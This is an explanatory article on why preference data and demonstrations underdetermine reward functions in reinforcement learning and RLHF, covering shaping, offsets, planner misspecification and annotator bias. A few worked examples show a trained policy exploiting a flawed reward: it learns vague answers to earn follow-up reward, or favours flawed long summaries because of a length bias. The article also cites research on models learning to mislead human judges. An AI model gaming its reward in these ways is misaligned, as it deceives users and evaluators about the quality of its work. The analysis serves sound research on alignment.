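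The problem can arise without randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a room through an exit with a reward of −3, or take a two-step detour. If each step of the detour has a reward of −1, the detour is better, and if each step has a reward of −2, the exit is better. Someone who compares single steps will prefer a step of the detour to the exit in both cases.

One solution for the gamble is to ask people directly about risky options. A person who prefers a coin flip between winning and losing to a guaranteed 0 must value a win at more than 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between such lotteries over whole runs determine the reward except for positive scaling, potential shaping with equal starting potentials, and changes to unreachable steps. The comparisons therefore determine the ranking of all policies without relying on people's mistakes.

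### Adding a constant to every step

Comparisons can also fail when some runs last longer than others, and noise does not help in this case. Knox and colleagues use the example of a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, until the agent reaches a goal. If the shortest route takes four steps, its return is −4, while a ten-step route has a return of −10, so the best policy is to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

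Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes it from −1 to 1. The four-step route then has a return of 4 and the ten-step route has a return of 10, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever.

Comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal this change. Suppose one square holds a coin worth an extra point, and a person compares two clips of two steps each, only one of which crosses that square. The clips are worth −1 and −2 under the original reward, and 3 and 2 under the new one. The gap is one point under either reward, so the person prefers the clip with the coin 73% of the time in both cases. In general, adding $c$ to every step adds $nc$ to every clip of $n$ steps, which cancels when the model subtracts one total from the other.

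This is consistent with the finding that noisy comparisons of fragments fix the reward of every possible step, because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of unequal length. If someone compares one ordinary step with two ordinary steps, the totals are −1 and −2 under the original reward and 1 and 2 under the new one. The person prefers the shorter fragment 73% of the time under the original reward and 27% of the time under the new one, which reveals the sign of the step reward.

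Adding a constant to the reward is harmless in a task that never ends, provided there is discounting. With γ at 0.9, adding 2 to every step is the same as potential shaping with a potential of −20 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. But a state that ends the run must have a potential of zero, so shaping would add 20 to the last step instead of 2. This makes up for the later bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. If every step gains only 2, the agent isn't compensated for those bonuses, so it loses reward by finishing early.

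Christiano and colleagues set the average of their learned rewards to zero, which selects one constant from the infinitely many that fit the comparisons equally well. If every run has the same length, the choice of constant doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to each return. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why researchers so often make every run equally long. In their experiments on grids where runs could end early, learning from summed rewards worked extremely badly without a special correction, whether the preferences were simulated or human.

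### Unknown discount rates and preferences based on regret

The remaining failure occurs when each clip contains a single step. Comparisons can then show that entering the far corner of the grid is worth 10 and entering the near corner is worth 6, but not the discount rate, which determines where the robot should go. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model systems learn from clips of length one. This makes no difference if the task is to write a single response, because there are no later rewards to discount. It matters if someone uses the same reward in a longer task, such as a conversation with many turns.

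Knox and colleagues propose that people may be judging decisions instead of adding up rewards. They define the regret of an action as the value of the best available action minus the value of the one taken, and the regret of a clip as the sum of its actions' regrets. For the robot in the middle of the bottom row, moving up has a regret of 0 and moving right into the near corner has a regret of 8.1 − 6 = 2.1. Someone who compares these moves by immediate reward will prefer moving right more than 99% of the time, since it earns 6 and moving up earns nothing, but will prefer moving up 89% of the time if they compare by regret instead.

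If people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons always identify the optimal policies. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the top-ranked clips show what to do in each state. This holds with or without noise, with runs of different lengths, and with an unknown discount rate. But it relies on the demanding assumption that people can recognize optimal behavior.

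Knox and colleagues tested both models by hiring people online to compare clips from a delivery game. The driver earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and policies trained with the regret model matched people's interests better. The study used one simple game, so it doesn't show how people judge other tasks.

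For single responses from a language model, the regret and summed-reward theories make the same prediction. Knox and colleagues note that regret and summed reward agree whenever both clips start from the same state, both end the task, and transitions are deterministic. Two responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions in the standard setup.

### One prompt and one response

The same setup leaves little ambiguity. The prompt is the starting state and the response ends the run, so the potential is $\Phi(x)$ at the prompt and zero afterwards. Potential shaping then turns $r(x,y)$ into $r(x,y) - \Phi(x)$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that shaping in this setting is exactly an offset that depends only on the prompt. For example, it might add 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtract 7 from the reward of every response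 to another.

Adding an offset $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt does not change the preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any set of comparisons therefore has the same likelihood with or without the offset.

The offset also has no effect on the best policy under the KL penalty. It cancels there just as a single constant does, and because the probabilities sum to one for each prompt separately, the offset can be different for every prompt. The ratio between the probabilities of two responses depends on their rewards only through the difference:

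$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, invert this relation to recover the difference in reward from the two policies.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the first a probability of 20% and the second 80%. The table shows what happens under different rewards and penalties.

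| Rewards of the two responses | β | Chance that an annotator prefers the first | Probability of the first after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 102 and 101 | 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 88% | 65% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 65% |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 88% | 40% |

Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same results as rewards of 2 and 1. But doubling the rewards has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β, and doubling β as well cancels this effect.

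Comparisons can reveal the doubling, since the annotator now prefers the first response 88% of the time, but only if the developer has assumed the right temperature. A developer who assumes a temperature of 1 when the true value is 2 will infer rewards that are half as large as they should be. If the developer then sets β to 1, training will produce the same policy as the true rewards would with β set to 2. A developer who picks β by trying several values and looking at the results can correct for this mistake without noticing it.

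Developers sometimes change the scale to make training more stable. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common practice of subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average only shifts the rewards by a constant, but dividing changes the effective penalty. If the standard deviation is 2, for example, training on the divided rewards with β = 0.1 gives the same policy as training on the original rewards with β = 0.2.

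### How direct preference optimization uses the equivalence

Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on these equivalence classes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards, it proves, predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, so any reward in the right class is enough for training a policy.

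They then prove that, under mild assumptions, every class contains a reward function equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between some policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, with the offset $c(x)$ set to zero. In the example above, with β at 1, training raises the probability of the first response from 20% to about 40% and lowers that of the second from 80% to about 60%. With the unrounded probabilities, the formula gives rewards of 0.70 and −0.30. Starting from rewards of 102 and 101 gives the same rewards, because the trained policy is the same. A developer who considers only rewards of this form therefore picks one member of each class without losing generality.

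In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the rewards that the data cannot distinguish are the same ones that lead to the same policy here. With a known temperature and enough comparisons between responses to each prompt, the data determine the reward up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. With a known β, adding such an offset leaves the trained policy unchanged, but any other change to the reward alters it. The remaining ambiguity therefore cannot affect the policy, but the policy depends on everything the data determine about the reward. If the aim were only to find the best response to each prompt, the order of the responses would be enough.

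With the penalty, the trained policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose a prompt has three responses that are equally likely before training, and β is 1. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the best response a probability of 67% after training, while rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 give it 49%, although both sets rank the responses identically. Lamparth and colleagues warn that two reward models can rank all responses identically and still produce different policies.

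### Where the offset still matters

The offset can affect training even though it doesn't change the final optimum. Rafailov and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can become unstable without a suitable normalization. A simple training algorithm samples a response and adjusts its probability in proportion to the reward. In the example with starting probabilities of 20% and 80%, if the rewards are 2 and 1, the algorithm changes the log-odds of the first response by +1.6 when it samples that response and by −0.2 when it samples the other. With rewards of 102 and 101, the changes are +81.6 and −20.2. The average change is +0.16 in both cases, but the algorithm needs far more samples to estimate it with the larger rewards. This is a practical reason to subtract a baseline, such as the score of a human-written answer.

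The offset also changes the score that a policy appears to achieve. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding $c(x)$ raises the best achievable value by the average of $c(x)$ over the prompts. This is a problem for methods that encourage the policy to try new responses by favoring reward functions with a high achievable value, because an offset can raise that value without making any response better than another. One solution is to measure rewards relative to a fixed policy. In the example, the average reward is 1.4 for the trained policy and 1.2 for the reference policy. Adding 100 to both rewards raises these averages to 101.4 and 101.2, but the difference is still 0.2.

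Another way to fix the offset is to give one response a known reward. If "I don't know" always has a reward of 0, an answer with a reward of 2 is better than admitting ignorance and one with a reward of −1 is worse. Comparing answers with "I don't know" therefore places responses to different prompts on a common scale.

The cancellation assumes that annotators compare responses to the same prompt and that their choices depend only on the difference in reward. It also assumes that the comparisons connect the responses to one another. If annotators compare the first response with the second and the third with the fourth, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, the data do not determine the gap in reward between the pairs. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 then fit the data as well as rewards of 2, 1, 11 and 10, although the two sets lead to very different policies.

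Finally, the response must not influence which prompt comes next. Suppose a model can give a clear first answer, with a reward of 2, or a vague one, with a reward of 1. The user says thanks after the clear answer and asks a follow-up question after the vague one, and the model's next response gets a reward of 1 either way. The total reward is 3 with the clear answer and 2 with the vague one. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to the follow-up question does not change comparisons between those responses, but it raises the total for the vague answer to 7, so a policy trained to maximize the total would learn to be vague. In a task with several turns, an offset on one prompt is harmless only if earlier rewards change to compensate, as they do in potential shaping.

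### How much of the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse considers the ambiguity mostly harmless in practice. Skalse proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over successor states and positive scaling. Boltzmann-rational behavior and Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs leave only changes of these kinds undetermined, so either is enough to tell which of any two policies is better. Optimal behavior is less informative but still enough to find an optimal policy. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, which may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance, as in the gamble that yields 9 or 11.

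Skalse attaches two conditions to the conclusion. The first is that the environment stays the same, since Skalse and colleagues prove that even small changes in where actions lead can make a learned reward useless. The second is that people behave or choose as the model assumes. Every theorem about what the data determine depends on a correct formula linking rewards to choices, and human choices are unlikely to follow any of these formulas exactly. If the formula is wrong, the reward that best fits unlimited data may not be in the same class as the true one.

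## Wrong models of how people act on their preferences

An observer who doesn't know how a person turns rewards into choices has to infer both the rewards and that process from the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be done without further assumptions, even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

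### One behavior, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. Behavior reveals only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. If the grid robot always heads for the far corner, each of these pairs fits:

| Planner | Reward function |
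|---|---|
| Maximizes return | 10 for the far corner, 6 for the near corner |
| Minimizes return | −10 for the far corner, −6 for the near corner |
| Follows fixed habits and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the robot actually makes, 0 for any other |

Their argument has six steps:

1. Unlimited observation of a person fixes the policy $p(R)$, but neither $p$ nor $R$ separately.
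2. For every reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. The planner that ignores rewards always does. Without assumptions about the planner, behavior therefore rules out no reward function at all.
3. An observer might then appeal to Occam's razor and choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
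4. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs in the table only add a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
5. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. The anti-rational pair is therefore about as simple as the rational one.
6. A pair that people would find reasonable also has to identify the person's mistakes and how serious they were. This information isn't in the policy, so the reasonable pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

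Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a reward function from its negative, and it probably favors a pair with no real preferences over the right one.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, and Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they can't define exactly what a reasonable one is. They present step 6 as a conjecture. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people would have to specify the size of the effect for each product. The minus sign problem doesn't depend on this conjecture, so it is the more secure result.

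This is a partial identifiability result, since many rewards fit unlimited data, but the ambiguity is much worse than when the planner is known. With a known planner, observing an expert in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. That doesn't help here, because a robot that minimizes the negative of the reward behaves exactly like the rational robot in every grid. If an agent can't exclude any reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

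The result explains why models of human error matter. Calling an action mistaken or deliberate involves an assumption about whether the person wanted its result. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and compare the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". People do work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share some of these assumptions.

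The same argument applies to comparisons of text. An annotator who tends to choose the response with the lower reward, and whose reward function is $-r$, produces the same labels as a Bradley–Terry annotator with reward function $r$. Few people would object to ruling out the first annotator by assumption. But suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time. They may value the extra length at one point of reward, or they may care only about accuracy but have a bias toward length that affects their choices as much as one point of reward would. Both explanations predict the same labels, however many are collected, but a developer should train the model to write longer answers only if the first is correct.

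### Which wrong models are harmless

In practice, researchers assume a planner and hope that it is close enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when it is. Suppose a person with reward $R$ behaves according to a model $g$, but the observer assumes a model $f$ and infers a reward $\hat{R}$ such that $f(\hat{R}) = g(R)$. The assumed model is robust if $\hat{R}$ is always equivalent to $R$, meaning that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that $f$ would determine the reward up to equivalence if it were correct, and that every behavior $g$ can produce is one $f$ can produce too.

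A wrong model passes this test exactly when, for each reward the person might have, it predicts their actual behavior from some equivalent reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational robot with α = 2 and rewards of 10 and 6 behaves just like one with α = 1 and rewards of 20 and 12. An observer who wrongly assumes α is 1 will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones, but the inferred rewards still rank every policy correctly.

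The robot that picks a random move 10% of the time is using epsilon-greedy choice. In the middle of the bottom row, it moves up about 93% of the time and makes each of the other two moves about 3% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with α = 1 will infer that moving up is worth 3.3 points more than either alternative. The true gaps are about 1.5 and 2.1 points, so the observer identifies the best move but overestimates its advantage.

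The table shows what an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can rely on when the person is different in some way.

| How the person really differs | Are the optimal policies sure to be right? | Is the ranking of all policies sure to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Another temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Epsilon-greedy choice | Yes | No |
| Any other rule that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Yes | No |
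| Another discount rate | No | No |
| Another belief about where actions lead | No | No |

The model of perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no errors by either standard. An essay summarizing these results, also called *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the Boltzmann model gives reasonable answers in a fairly broad range of situations.

The Boltzmann model has this advantage because its data reveal the scale of the rewards, which the intended use doesn't require. Scale makes no difference to the ranking of policies, so an error that affects only the scale is harmless. Optimal behavior reveals exactly which actions are optimal and nothing else, so it contains no unneeded information that an error could affect harmlessly. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a model that would be adequate if true tolerates no errors exactly when its equivalence classes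 are the same as those of the intended use.

In RLHF with single responses, the two sets of classes match exactly, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. But by Skalse and Abate's rule, this match also means that any error in the Bradley–Terry model can change the trained policy.

Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses 80% of the time, however large the gap in reward. A developer who assumes the Bradley–Terry model will learn which response is better but will infer a gap of 1.4 points for every pair. If the two responses were equally likely before training and β is 1, training on the inferred reward gives the better one a probability of 80%. Training on the true reward would give it 52% for a gap of 0.1 points and 99% for a gap of 5 points.

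### Small errors in the discount rate

Suppose a robot uses a discount factor of 0.89, but an observer assumes it is 0.9 and also plans to use the inferred reward at 0.9. Two possible reward functions differ only at the center of the grid. Under the first, the center has no effect. Under the second, the robot gains 890 points for entering the center and loses 1,000 for leaving it on the next move. The robot discounts that loss to 890 points, so the gain and loss cancel and it behaves the same way under both reward functions. At a discount factor of 0.9, however, the loss is worth 900 points, so passing through the center loses 10 points overall. Because the robot's behavior is the same in both cases, the observer draws the same conclusion, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

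This is potential shaping with the wrong discount rate. If the rates were even closer, larger payments would have the same effect. Beliefs about the environment cause a similar problem. If someone thinks a slippery floor is equally likely to take them to either of two squares, rewards of 1,002 and −998 average 2 by their reckoning, the same as rewards of 2 and 2. If the real chances are 51% and 49%, the first pair averages 22.

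Payments like these look contrived. Skalse and Abate considered whether prior knowledge about the reward would help and found that it mostly doesn't, but their test counted every error as a failure, however small. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error instead. To compare two reward functions, they replace each with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, rescale the results to the same length, and take half the distance between them. The distance is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies identically and 1 for a reward and its negative, unless that reward makes all policies equally good. Skalse and Abate report in their longer study that, by this measure too, even slightly wrong discount rates or beliefs about the environment can lead to very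 large errors.

None of this affects comparisons of single responses, which have no later steps. For these comparisons, the move to language models removed the two most dangerous errors from the model of human choice. The errors return when annotators judge one turn of a long conversation or one stage of a coding task, because the annotator has to guess how the rest will go and the developer has to guess what the annotator expected.

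### Does a better model give a better reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the inferred reward improves as the model of the person improves. To study misspecification separately from identifiability, they assumed that a single reward best explains the person's behavior.

Their first result is that, for any finite set of observed actions that can vary continuously, there could be a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether they like high or low numbers. The observer sees one choice, 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range around 1. The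 person rarely picks from this range because it is so narrow, so their behavior as a whole hardly differs from the model.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to be exactly where the observed actions are. More choices by the same person would mostly fall outside that tiny range and expose the error. The two rewards at the center of the grid always produce the same behavior, so more data would not help distinguish them.

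Their second result is positive. Let $\theta$ be the true parameters of the reward and $\hat{\theta}$ the inferred ones. Let $\pi_{\text{true}}$ be the person's policy and $\pi_{\text{model}}$ the policy that the assumed model predicts from the true reward. Then, under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{true}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{model}})\big].$$

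The right-hand side averages the KL divergence over the states the person visits. If κ is 0.5, for example, an average divergence of 0.01 means the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Improving the model enough to halve the divergence also halves this limit.

The main condition is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the reward parameters change, with a minimum curvature of κ. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone switch from vanilla to chocolate, raising it further must never make them switch back. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a three-by-three grid where moving up is optimal when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

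The condition also rules out partial identifiability. If two sets of parameters predicted the same behavior, every action would have to be more probable at their midpoint than under either set, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one. Misspecification and identifiability are therefore harder to separate than the paper suggests. When behavior depends only weakly on some part of the reward, κ is close to zero and the bound allows very large errors.

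Hong and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much a wrong discount rate can change behavior. For rates of 0.89 and 0.9, four possible moves and rewards of at most 10, this limit on the KL divergence is about 73, which is far too high to be useful. Their positive result is therefore compatible with Skalse and Abate's warning about discount rates. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring errors by the ordinary distance between rewards, because it can be small for rewards that lead to opposite behavior, such as 0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome, and large for rewards that may lead to the same behavior, such as 1 and 100.

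In experiments, the inferred reward was more stable than the worst cases suggest. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava, a goal worth 3 points and a closer stopping place worth 1. In these grids, 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. As their behavior moved away from the assumed model, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the observer must infer where the landing pad is.

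They also collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play toward the imitation. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the inference. But the observer inferred only one number in each of these experiments. A reward model for text has to learn about many qualities at once, and the comparisons may contain almost no information about some of them.

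In a Bradley–Terry reward model that adds up weighted features, a pair of responses that differ by one unit in a single feature adds 0.25 to the curvature for that feature's weight if their rewards are equal, but only 0.007 if their rewards differ by five points. A pair that doesn't differ in that feature adds nothing. A guarantee like Hong and colleagues' could therefore hold for the weights that comparisons measure well, but not for the others.

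### When it is better not to infer anything

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm from people's biases with the harm from ignoring them. They simulated their subjects, because nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward without already knowing what that person wants. Their starting point was the equation for the value of a state to a rational agent:

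$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

Changing one part of this equation produces a particular bias. For example, a lower γ makes someone short-sighted, and raising the probabilities of good outcomes makes them optimistic. Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

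When the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behavior did, the exception being a distorted sense of gains and losses. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic almost the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by going off the road, depending on how much they valued speed. The observer then typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

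Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made the observer's inference much worse and did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its original beliefs.

The grid robot shows how this can happen. Suppose it is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1 but has a discount rate of 0.7. In the middle of the bottom row, it moves right, into the near corner, 72% of the time. The observer assumes a discount rate of 0.9 and starts with 50% credence in the real rewards and 50% in the swapped ones, which put 10 points in the near corner and 6 in the far corner. At a rate of 0.9, the probability of moving right is 9% under the real rewards and 77% under the swapped ones, so seeing that move reduces the observer's credence in the real rewards to 11%. With the correct discount rate, the observer's credence would fall only to 42% after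 a move right and would rise to 98% after a move up.

The observer's model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even modeling a short-sighted person with the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped.

Most of these biases affect planning over several steps, so they have little to do with comparing two finished responses. A distorted sense of reward could still affect such comparisons. For example, if annotators barely distinguish between good and excellent answers, their labels may rank the answers correctly but understate the gap. Chan and colleagues didn't test comparisons, so their results don't show how much this would matter for text.

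### Options the person never considered

A model of choice also has to specify what the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

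Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids with lava and grouped them by how the person's real options overlapped with the ones the robot assumed. They measured loss as how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the right set of options. The median loss was zero in every group, because the mistake usually didn't change the robot's behavior enough to matter. The average loss was close to zero when the best option was available to the person and the robot knew about it.

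The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option and also left out some of the options the person really had. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot included all of the person's real options, the average loss was only 0.23. In the worst cases, the person had chosen the better of two bad routes, but it was the worst of all the routes the robot considered, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava.

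Comparisons largely avoid this problem. Freedman and colleagues point out that someone comparing two options is choosing between just those two, so the robot doesn't have to guess what else they considered. This advantage over demonstrations disappears if developers treat a user's edit, or an answer a contractor wrote, as better than everything else that person could have written. Annotators can also overlook part of a response, such as an error in the middle of a long answer, and then they aren't judging quite the same text that the reward model scores.

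### Training people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how people choose so that their choices match the assumed model. Participants learned the rewards of a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' study, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to get some participants to choose by summed reward and others by regret.

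In the first experiment, some of the 124 participants saw the summed reward or regret of each route on screen. Their choices followed the displayed measure significantly more closely than a control group's did, and the reward functions learned from their choices generally led to near-optimal behavior more often. But the display relied on the true reward, which nobody knows in practice.

The second experiment avoided this by teaching people to calculate one of the measures themselves, with 10 participants in each group. Both kinds of training changed people's choices as intended, but only training in regret led to better reward functions. Training in summed reward led to comparatively poor ones. One possible reason is that summed rewards can leave the best policy undetermined even when people follow the model perfectly. If so, correcting the misspecification would not solve the identifiability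 problem.

When participants had to apply their training to a different game, those trained to use summed reward still did so, but training in regret no longer had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. Rewording the question, which would be the easiest method, worked only for some combinations of model and setting.

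Because summed reward and regret agree for single responses, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks. In their experiments, participants had learned a known reward function, so the researchers could check that training brought participants' choices closer to it. Developers can't make this check with text annotators, who have their own preferences that can't be observed directly. If a developer trains annotators to ignore length and they stop choosing longer answers, the developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the training removed a bias or suppressed a real preference for detail.

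## Annotator error and disagreement

Developers often use "noise" for any label that doesn't fit their model of how annotators choose. Suppose an annotator comparing two summaries of an article picks a long one with a mistake over a short, accurate one. The label doesn't show why the annotator chose it, but the effect of collecting more labels depends on the reason.

| Why the annotator picked the long summary | What more labels of the same kind would do |
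|---|---|
| Random slip: they clicked the wrong button | Average the slips out |
| Systematic bias: long texts impress them, whatever the content | Confirm the bias |
| Missing information: they had no time to read the article and overlooked the mistake | Confirm the oversight, if other annotators are equally rushed |
| Real difference: they care more about detail than about a small mistake | Measure how common this preference is, without settling whom the model should please |

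Choices that result from slips, biases or missing information count as annotator errors because the annotator would choose differently with full information and time to think. An annotator who disagrees with others because they care more about detail has not made an error.

Random slips are the easiest annotator errors to deal with. If the accurate summary has a reward one point higher and annotators answer at random 10% of the time, the share who pick it falls from 73% to 71%. Most annotators still pick it, and a developer who knows the slip rate can recover the true gap. A developer who ignores the slips will infer a gap of 0.89 points instead of 1. Slips also make a reward model trained on a given number of labels less precise, which limits how much a policy can gain from it.

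### How often annotators agree

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that their labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time when judging summaries, and that researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported 73% agreement among the labelers who supplied the training data and 77% among a separate group. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

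Newer datasets often contain several votes on each comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) names four of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) and reports that the people or language models judging the comparisons disagree on a substantial fraction of them. People also disagree about questions that have a right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether computer programs were correct, and the correlation between different people's verdicts was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

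Different causes of disagreement can produce the same agreement rate. Agreement of 73% could mean that everyone has the same reward function, the two responses in every pair differ in reward by about 1.65 points, and each person picks the better one 84% of the time. It could also mean that 84% of people firmly prefer one response, 16% firmly prefer the other, and nobody makes mistakes. Or everyone might agree on about 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites an analysis of real datasets by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which found that disagreement often came from unclear tasks, differences in style or refusals to answer, and not simply from mistakes.

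### A bias that every annotator shares

High agreement doesn't rule out error either, because annotators may all make the same mistake. Let $r$ be the reward that annotators would endorse on reflection, and let $b$ be a bias that makes some responses more attractive than they should be. If annotators otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big([r(x,y_1) + b(x,y_1)] - [r(x,y_2) + b(x,y_2)]\big).$$

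This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $r + b$. With unlimited comparisons, a flexible enough reward model will learn $r + b$, up to an offset for each prompt. But the comparisons don't determine how that sum divides into reward and bias, because for any function $h$, a true reward of $r + h$ with a bias of $b - h$ produces the same labels. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a planner from a reward.

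Suppose the bias adds 0.5 points to a summary's apparent reward for every 100 words. The accurate summary has 100 words and a true reward of 2, and the flawed one has 400 words and a true reward of 1. Annotators choose as though the rewards were 2.5 and 3, so they pick the flawed summary 62% of the time. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the estimate of that percentage more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. If the two summaries are equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the trained policy will produce the flawed one more than 99% of the time. If it were trained on the true reward, it would produce the accurate one more than 99.99% of the time.

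Some shared biases, such as favoring whichever response comes first, are easier to remove because a response's position can't be part of its quality. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points to the first response, and response A is one point better than response B. The judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 62% of the time when B does. Those percentages correspond to gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 points, so the true gap is their average, 1, and the bias is half their difference, 0.5.

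*DIAL* (2026), which studies language models acting as judges, gives a general condition for separating position bias from the scores of $N$ responses. Each comparison is a row of a matrix, with 1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, plus a column recording which of the two came first. The comparisons determine the position bias, and the scores up to an additive constant, exactly when the matrix has rank $N$.

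The same calculation shows that length bias, unlike order bias, can't be separated from reward. A column for length bias would contain the difference in length for each pair. That column is a weighted sum of the others, with each response's length as its weight, so adding it can't raise the rank above $N - 1$. A developer can swap the order of two responses without changing either one, but changing a response's length produces a different response.

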